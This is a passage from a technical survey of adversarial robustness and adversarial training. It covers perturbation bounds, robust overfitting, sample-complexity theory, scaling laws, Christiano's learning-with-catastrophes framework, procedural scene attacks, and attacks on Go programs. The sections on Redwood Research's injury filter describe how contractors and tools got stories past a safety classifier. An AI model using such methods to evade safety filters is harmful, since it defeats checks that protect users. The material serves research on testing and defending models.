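The adversaries so far could change every feature by a small amount. Another common approach limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. This lets an adversary make a large change to a few features. For a linear classifier, this adversary reduces the margin by the permitted length times $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The table applies both limits to the earlier example and adds a classifier with half the original weight on each weak feature.

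| Weight on each weak feature | Margin, no change | Margin, each feature changed by up to 0.2 | Margin, total length up to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The classifier that best resists the first adversary fails against the second. Relying on one strong feature helps when every feature can change slightly, but hurts when an adversary can concentrate on that feature. The intermediate classifier resists both adversaries, which is the aim of training against the worst case over several kinds of change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes this approach. It claims good results for ordinary adversarial training only against the kind of change used in training.

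Mądry and colleagues reported more transfer than this. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network also kept good accuracy against PGD attacks that made changes with a total length of up to 4.5. The per-pixel limit covers every change of total length up to 0.3, but not longer changes that concentrate on a few pixels.

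The measured accuracy may be high only because PGD failed to find adversarial examples. The network's first layer had become a set of thresholds that ignore small changes to dark pixels. Below a threshold the gradient is zero, so it gives PGD no information about which dark pixels to brighten, although a perturbation of total length 4.5 is enough to push several of them over the threshold. Even for per-pixel changes, robustness dropped sharply soon after the limit exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

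### Robustness to most perturbations

In many uses, perturbations come from camera noise or weather rather than from someone trying to cause a mistake, and such perturbations can be far less likely to cause one. In the linear example, an adversary who can change each feature by any amount between $-0.2$ and 0.2 can always make the full classifier give a wrong answer. If the changes are random within the same limits, a standard probability bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the chance of a wrong answer below one in 70 billion.

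Probabilistically robust learning asks for correct answers on most perturbations instead of all of them. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents it as a balance between average-case and worst-case performance. The method replaces the inner maximum with the CVaR of the loss over random perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\text{CVaR}_\rho\big(\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\big)\right]$$

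Here the CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations of a given image. With $\rho=1$, minimising it is the same as training on random noise. As $\rho$ approaches zero, it approaches the worst-case loss, ignoring any set of perturbations with zero probability. The program estimates the CVaR from sampled perturbations, so a small $\rho$ requires many samples per image.

Zhang and colleagues compared such methods with adversarial training in a benchmark of 222 models on seven datasets. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. As in their report, the fourth column covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying those figures by ordinary accuracy gives the last column, an estimate for all test images.

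| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Right under at least 99% of noise, among correctly classified images | The same, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggest that separate methods for it may have little practical use. That conclusion depends on excluding images that the network gets wrong even without noise. They argue that consistently giving a wrong answer is not robustness, and they treat the inclusion of such images in Robey's code as a likely flaw. But a wrong answer harms a user whether or not noise caused it. When all images are counted, PGD training ranks last, and training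 on random noise ranks first with about a tenth of the computing time.

With four times as much noise, the order changes, and the same calculation gives an average chance of a correct answer of about 80% after PGD training, 66% after training on random noise and 45% after ordinary training. PGD training also held up better under the two other noise distributions that Zhang and colleagues tried. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice when the noise may be much stronger than expected, or when someone may choose the perturbation. For mild, accidental noise, training on random noise gave more correct answers, but an attacker could still fool the network trained this way on every test image.

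## Why robustness learned on training data fails on new data

Suppose an attack always found the most damaging permitted change to a training image. Adversarial training could then produce a network that gives the right answer on every permitted version of every training image. The network could still fail on a new image, because training never covered the changes permitted around that image. Training lowers the average on the left, over $n$ training images, but users need the average on the right, over all images, to be low:

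$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Accuracy under attack can be far lower on new data than on training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially the whole training set correctly under attack. Its accuracy was about 87% on unaltered test images but only 47% on attacked ones. A weak attack can't explain this gap between training and test results, because the network resisted the same kind of attack on the training images. On MNIST, the gap was small and robust test accuracy was about 90%.

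### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on new images, or at least get no worse, when training continues after they have fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they cut the training step size to a tenth after 100 passes through the data, and robust test error briefly fell to 43.2%. As training continued, robust error kept falling on the training images but rose to 51.4% on the test images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on all four image datasets they tried.

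| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Ordinary test error, at the lowest point and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

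On the three smaller datasets, ordinary test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by 7 or 8 percentage points. A developer who watched only the training loss and ordinary test error would have seen steady progress. The ImageNet figures come from further training a network that another team released, and the final error varied a lot between epochs.

Robust overfitting differs from the sudden collapse that can follow training on single-step attacks. Testing the training images with a stronger attack is enough to detect that collapse. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training, and detecting it requires images held out of training.

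The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out images. Using 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues picked a version of a ResNet-18 with a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the best version. Plain PGD training with early stopping also reached a robust error of 42.3%, lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES on the same architecture under the same attack, although researchers had regarded TRADES as a clear improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its training, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

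Training to the end with penalties on large parameters or standard variations of the training images did no better than stopping early. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but they still overfitted. Early stopping avoids the extra error from long training, but it leaves a robust error above 40% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues say that neither classical statistics nor newer accounts of deep learning fully explain the overfitting.

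### How many examples robustness needs

Part of the gap may come from too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm. In their model, each of the two classes is normally distributed, and the class means are negatives of each other.

For example, suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each has a mean of $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 5. Which class has the positive mean varies by feature and must be learned from data. Given one labelled example, a learner can multiply the example's features by its label and use the results as the weights of a linear classifier. On new examples, the classifier's margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000.

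The weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An adversary who can change each feature by $\varepsilon=0.25$, a twentieth of its natural variation, can therefore lower the margin by a quarter of that total, or about 10,200. The classifier then fails on slightly more than half of examples. On ordinary inputs the errors in the weights largely cancel, but the adversary can exploit all of them at once.

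Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the classifier fails on fewer than one example in 1,000. More generally, when one example is enough for ordinary learning and $\varepsilon$ is not too small, the number $n$ needed for robust learning satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

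where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples, apart from the logarithm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, for which $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

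The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ needs only one example, because rounding undoes every small change. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is much easier to learn on them. Photographs have no simple rounding rule, but they don't follow two normal distributions either, so neither model can be used to predict how much data robust learning on CIFAR-10 would need.

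### When fitting the training set robustly is not enough

More data may also fail to help if the learner uses proper learning, as is usual. In proper learning, the developer fixes a class of classifiers, such as all networks of one design, and training returns a member of that class. Given enough examples, minimising the ordinary training error works if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

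If a class of predictors has a finite VC dimension, a proper learner, which must choose its predictor from the class, can get close to the class's lowest ordinary error given enough examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this is not true of robust error. They construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets, even though some member of the class is perfectly robust.

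In a small example based on their construction, every classifier in the class labels 300 images of cats correctly, but errs on one altered version of each of exactly 100 of them. There is one classifier for every choice of 100 images, and no two classifiers err on the same altered version. Only 200 of the 300 images ever occur in use, so the classifier that errs only on altered versions of the other 100 is perfectly robust in practice.

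The learner draws 100 training images at random from those 200, with repeats, so it sees about 79 different ones. A huge number of classifiers have no flaws near any of these, so they all have a robust training error of zero. The training data contain no information about which one to choose. Whichever classifier the learner picks, an adversary can fool it on average on about 27% of the images that occur in use.

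A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because at most one of the three errs on any altered image. The vote is not a member of the class, so this is improper learning. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of permitted change, although the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

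The class in the proof is artificial, and nobody has shown that large neural networks behave like it. But the theorem does rule out a general argument that low robust training error on enough data must lead to low robust test error.

### When finding a robust classifier takes too long

Training may also fail to find a robust classifier because the search takes too much computation, even if one exists and the data is enough to identify it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They argue that the obstacle is computation rather than data.

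Suppose a developer has $K$ candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust, and picks the one with the lowest robust training error. The developer then needs on the order of $\log K/\delta$ examples to bring the robust error down to $\delta$. For $K=2^{1000}$ and $\delta=1\%$, this is about 69,000 examples, ignoring constants. A developer could manage that much data, but couldn't try $2^{1000}$ classifiers one by one.

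Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task on which they prove that no algorithm of a very common type avoids this problem. A simple linear classifier does well on unaltered inputs, and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine a classifier that resists even large perturbations. Such a classifier relies on structure in a few directions hidden among many directions of random noise. The two classes are well separated along these few directions, but many of their statistical averages match those of the noise.

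The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, each known to within a small error. Gradient descent is an example, because the gradient of the loss is an average over training examples. On this task, every such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions to resist even small perturbations.

Some algorithms fall outside this framework, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new input with individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect the task to be hard for those too, but cannot prove it. Their theorem shows that computation can be the obstacle to robustness, but they have no evidence that photographs contain this kind of structure, so computation may not be the obstacle for real images.

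### How large a robust network must be

The size of the network imposes another limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study networks that fit noisy training data very closely. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions and a network with $p$ parameters, they prove that

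$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ points, but fitting them smoothly, with $L$ close to 1, takes about $nd$.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose the labels are random and equal to $+1$ or $-1$. One fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then fits all $n$ points with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

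$$e^{p}\,e^{-nd/L^2} = e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, a condition that rearranges to the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry gives a stronger bound than Hoeffding's inequality only when $L$ is moderate compared with $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem also requires that the network's weights not be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke prove the law can fail without this condition for networks with three or more layers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they left open.

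Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and call the comparison highly speculative. Images have far fewer independent directions of variation than they have pixels. With 15 to 150 such directions, the law requires between one and ten million parameters. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning implies a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

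The law sets a minimum number of parameters, but a network that meets it may still have a large Lipschitz constant. The law covers the fit to training data, not robust error on new data, and it applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the size requirement by ending training before the error falls that low, and they cite the results of Rice and colleagues as support.

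### When the training loss is the wrong target

So far we have used the training loss, a surrogate such as cross-entropy, in place of the number of errors. A surrogate is consistent if, whenever its average approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate also approaches its own. In ordinary two-class learning, all the usual convex losses are consistent.

When an adversary can perturb inputs, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes a counterexample in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A classifier outputs a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where it outputs a tiny negative one. As the scores shrink to zero, its worst-case surrogate loss approaches the minimum. But the adversary can move any point to the centre or away from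 it and so make the classifier wrong on every input, whereas a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on only half.

For two-class problems, a loss $\phi$ of the margin is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_{\alpha}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0)$$

A convex loss can't satisfy this condition, because its average at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero. Some losses that level off for badly wrong answers do satisfy it. Convex losses are still consistent for many distributions. If the data distribution has a probability density, convex losses are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest possible adversarial error is essentially unique. It isn't unique in the counterexample, because "always yes" and "always no" tie for the lowest error.

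Consistency alone doesn't determine how low the surrogate loss must be to ensure few errors, but Frank's 2025 bounds address this for the losses most often used in adversarial training. If the loss is consistent for every distribution, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. Under mild conditions on the loss, the same kind of bound holds if the best attack never leaves the two classes almost equally likely at any point. In other cases where the loss is consistent, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on the distribution.

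The simplest case is the one closest to image classification, where a perfectly robust classifier exists. Every misclassified input then has a surrogate loss of at least $\phi(0)$, so

$$\text{adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{adversarial surrogate loss}}{\phi(0)}$$

For two-class cross-entropy, $\phi(0)=\log 2\approx0.69$, and an average worst-case loss of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial error of at most about 1.4%. The choice of surrogate therefore matters little when the worst-case loss on new data can get close to zero. These bounds all apply to the loss over the whole distribution, so they don't guarantee a low adversarial error on new data for a network that has a low loss only on its training images.

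### More data, larger networks and more computation

Extra images narrow the gap even without human labels. In one experiment by Rice and colleagues, an ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 additional images, and a ResNet-18 was trained adversarially on these along with the original training set. Its best robust test error was 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra images. Adding these images was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. The error still varied so much between training passes that it averaged 47.1% over the last five, so the developer still had to choose when to stop.

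Image generators can supply far more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a scaling law for the adversarial training loss on test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E$$

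Here $L$ is the loss, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. With good images, the most efficient way to use more computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

According to the fitted law, the previous record holder used too large a network for its computing budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the earlier network, which had 267 million. The largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.7%, a record in 2024, with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so generated images alone were almost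 as useful as a mixture of generated and real ones. Robust accuracy was much lower on ImageNet, where the network that Rice and colleagues tested in 2020 reached at most 37.3%, even though the attack could change each pixel by only half as much.

Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their largest runs used hundreds of millions of times less computation. A law fitted to existing networks can't reliably predict performance so far outside its data, and a better architecture or training method would change the curve. The projection is therefore stronger evidence that scaling the 2024 methods is impractical than that robust accuracy can't exceed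 90%.

To test whether people could do better, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy was 90.5%, close to the projected ceiling. The comparison is rough because the participants were few and belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted the network, and images designed to fool people might have lowered the human score.

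Bartoldson and colleagues did find a flaw in the benchmark. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A change of 8 levels out of 255 can erase the evidence for the right label on about 7% of these very small photographs, and misclassifying them is not a mistake in any useful sense. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and human accuracy rises to 96.5%. The attack still fools the network on about one in five of the remaining images.

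## Searching the whole task for failures

An adversary that can change each pixel by 8 levels out of 255 only tests a classifier on near copies of images the developer already has. But a self-driving car may fail on a scene unlike any in its training data. To find such failures, the adversary needs to be able to choose any input the task allows, such as any scene, story or sequence of moves in a game.

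### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano described a training problem he called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is something the developer will not accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. The learner goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward and a transcript of everything it observed and did. The learner should earn a high total reward, but a single catastrophic transcript in real use counts as complete failure.

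During training the developer has an oracle, a person or process that can recognise a catastrophe in any transcript. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the system has acted in the world. After deployment there is no time to consult the oracle. It should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the learner's observations were plausible and the learner made a terrible decision. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, the problem could be unsolvable, because in some environments disaster follows whatever the learner does. Christiano also assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe in every environment.

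If calls to the oracle are free, training is simple. Before each episode, the developer follows three steps:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, let the learner act.

This process converges because every return to step 1 gives the learner a mistake to learn from, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes. For example, suppose every input offers a safe action and a catastrophic one, and one of $K$ candidate rules always picks the safe action. The learner follows the majority of the rules on its list. Whenever the search finds a catastrophe, at least half of the listed rules were wrong, and the learner removes them. It can therefore fail at most $\log_2 K$ times, which is 1,000 times if $K=2^{1000}$, before no catastrophes remain.

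The search in step 1 makes the procedure impractical because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. There are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-word requests. A computer that tried a trillion per second would need about $10^{82}$ seconds for one pass, and the example may require a thousand passes.

### The failures a search misses

Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. The adversary wins a game if its transcript is catastrophic. The developer trains the adversary on its wins and losses, and trains the first learner on every catastrophe. The first learner acts in the real world only after the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either.

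In 2018 Christiano gave the main reason to doubt this. Suppose finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. Finding the first $N$ then takes $2^{N+1}-2$ seconds, so a year of searching finds 23 failures, and a thousand years finds only 33. If real use searches a million times as much as the developer did, it will turn up about 20 more failures that training never corrected. Christiano thought this kind of gap was inevitable, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

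The rate of $2^N$ is only an illustration, and a task might have just 23 failures, all of which the search removes. But the developer can't easily tell whether any failures are left, because the adversary would also appear to have stopped finding them if the next one would take two years to find. Christiano still hoped that adversarial training could contribute to a solution, mainly with techniques that make the adversary's task easier. He was less worried that training might converge slowly or not at all.

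Researchers have tried this kind of training on computer-generated scenes, short stories and the board game Go.

### Scenes generated by a program

A search is easier when a few numbers determine the whole input. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) use a procedural generator, a program that turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into a picture and its correct label. The numbers control features such as the layout of a room, the lighting or a person's pose. The allowed set is every scene the program can generate.

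The same program produces the picture and the label, so the labels are exact and take almost no work to produce. The generator must produce only solvable scenes, or the search will find the most ambiguous scene. For example, nobody could identify a chair from its legs alone, so the generator limits how much of an object other objects can hide.

| Task | What the network must do | Numbers per scene | Scenes generated per second |
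|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | Find which way each point on a wavy, chequered surface faces | 25 | 8,700 |
| Chair-Simple | Mark the pixels that belong to a chair | 13 | 870 |
| Chair-Full | The same, with up to eight objects in the room | 69 | 350 |
| Pose | Locate a person's joints | 49 | 320 |

Their training method, Simple-PAT, runs 16 searches while the network learns. Each search uses CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws points from a bell-shaped distribution and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the points with the highest error. A training step works as follows:

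1. Draw 14 scenes from each of the 16 searches and 32 scenes at random, which makes 256.
2. Generate the pictures, run the network on them and record its errors.
3. Use the errors to guide the searches, which move after every second step.
4. Train the network on the same 256 pictures.

Every 40 steps, the program restarts the weakest quarter of the searches. A search counts as weak if its scenes are easy or if it is close to another search, so the 16 searches tend to stay spread out. Every picture is used for both the search and the training, so the method runs at about the speed of ordinary training. But it samples scenes very unevenly. On Normals, the most heavily sampled 0.1% of regions received 176 times as many scenes as they would have under random sampling.

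After training, Nugent and Deng attacked each network with a stronger search of two million scenes. Half came from a method that systematically divides up the space of scenes. The other half came from a version of CMA-ES that drew 512 points per update instead of 28 and attacked a network that was no longer changing. They trained five networks with each of five methods, and also tested every network on the worst scenes found for the other 24. This pooled attack used 50 million queries. The competing methods in the table are training on CVaR and on the tilted loss, which both reweight randomly drawn scenes.

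| Task and unit of error | Worst case, ordinary training | Worst case, best rival | Worst case, Simple-PAT | Median, ordinary training | Median, Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, degrees | 43.4 | 37.1 | 16.0 | 0.89 | 1.71 |
| Chair-Simple, cross-entropy | 4.77 | 3.16 | 0.72 | 0.000006 | 0.000019 |
| Chair-Full, cross-entropy | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.81 | 0.000019 | 0.000056 |
| Pose, millimetres | 569 | 547 | 320 | 16.1 | 26.9 |

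In the geometric mean over the four tasks, Simple-PAT's worst-case error was 3.15 times lower than with ordinary training and 2.63 times lower than with the best rival method. On every task, all five Simple-PAT networks had a lower worst-case error than any network trained another way. The median error was 1.7 to 3.4 times as high as with ordinary training, but still small. On Pose, the median error was about a centimetre higher, while the worst-case error was 25 centimetres lower.

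The remaining failures are severe. A network that gives every pixel a 50% chance of belonging to a chair has a cross-entropy of 0.69. On the worst scenes found for the two chair tasks, the Simple-PAT networks had a slightly higher average cross-entropy than that.

A developer who relied only on random tests would have chosen the wrong method. The worst loss on 65,536 random Chair-Simple scenes was 0.004 after ordinary training and 0.030 after Simple-PAT. But the search found scenes on which the loss after ordinary training was 1,200 times as high as its worst loss in the random test.

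The search also missed failures, especially on Chair-Full, the task with 69 numbers. When Nugent and Deng searched against each Simple-PAT network separately, the worst loss they found averaged 0.35. Adding scenes found while attacking other networks raised that average to 0.81 and reduced Simple-PAT's advantage over the best rival from a factor of 4.95 to 2.74. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from failures becoming harder to find. Even 0.81 is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

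Sudden jumps in the generator also make searching harder. A search moves from a bad scene to a similar but worse one, which helps only if similar scenes tend to have similar losses. In an early version of Chair-Simple, each object's colour depended on its other settings in a seemingly random way, so moving a chair slightly could completely change its colour. Separate searches against the Simple-PAT networks found an average worst loss of 0.17, while the pooled attack found 1.66. After Nugent and Deng removed these jumps, the two figures were 0.64 and 0.72.

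Even a long search can do worse than random sampling. On Chair-Simple, Nugent and Deng used a million queries to attack SAM 3, a large public model that marks objects in images. The highest loss the search found was 2.98, but 65,536 random scenes included one with a loss of 3.29.

These results cover only small networks and simple artificial rooms. A generator can produce only the kinds of scene its programmers thought to include, so a low worst-case loss would not rule out failures on real photographs.

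### A filter for injuries in stories

For most language tasks, no program can generate every possible input with its correct label. In its fan-fiction project, Redwood Research therefore let people write whatever text they liked and had people judge the results. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe the system in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimates the chance that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries another.

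The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on the results:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but received a score below 0.05. This round added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and contractors checked the paraphrases that fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
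- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested the replacements that lowered the score most. This added 4,904 examples.

For the finished system, the team chose a much stricter threshold of about 0.002. It rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, yet human judges found the filtered sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. At this threshold, the classifier was already very reliable before any adversarial training. In a test on 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, it missed two injuries before the three rounds of adversarial training and two after them.

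The test produced too few misses to show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary inputs. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000 snippets.

Failures became harder to find after adversarial training. The average time contractors took to find one rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the rewriting tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training seems to have removed some failures without adding many new ones.

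Finding failures by deliberate attack was far cheaper than finding them by random testing. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier would cost about $10,000 in labelling with random snippets and about $8 with the tool. However, the contractors could write a fourth sentence that the story model would almost never propose, so some of the failures they found might never occur in use.

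The failures that contractors found in the final classifier also seemed milder. In a sample of ten attacks on the original classifier, the most blatant involved a character losing his only hand. For the final classifier, it was a scene implying that someone's father had died. But the contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible, which rewarded borderline cases. After publication, one of the researchers used the tool to look for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In that story, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter.

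Redwood later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim of never producing an injury, and said that its first announcement had been too positive. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team suspected that the classifier had mainly learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. It learned even this only to a limited extent, since with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 it let through more than 99% of the held-out attacks written with the tool, although most such attacks contained injuries.

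The team blamed a small model, too few adversarial examples and infrequent retraining. They had updated the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. They therefore didn't see the result as evidence that adversarial training can't work. A better-run project might well have achieved more.

The choice of task was also a problem. A classifier that misunderstands a sentence fails through incompetence, which Christiano calls a benign failure. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but this would reveal little about whether adversarial training can prevent malign failures. The team proposed using tasks in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe.

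### Go programs that lose to weak players

Incompetence is less likely to explain failures in Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human. KataGo, an open-source program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

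An adversary trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, won 97% of games against a 2022 version with 4,096 visits per move. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it does not do so in time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of its authors learned to carry out this cyclic attack by hand and beat a range of superhuman programs.

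Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer, David Wu, had introduced the first in December 2022. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, he started about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness.

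They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, which could query the program's network but not access its parameters. The table compares the computation used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Type of attack | Attacker's computation, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
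| Undefended, 2022 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| Wu's defence, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| Wu's defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| Wu's defence, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| Wu's defence, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| Wu's defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, separately trained | 5% | 81% |
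| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 467% | 78% |

The last attacker's share is so high because the transformer had relatively little training and the figure includes the computation used for the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

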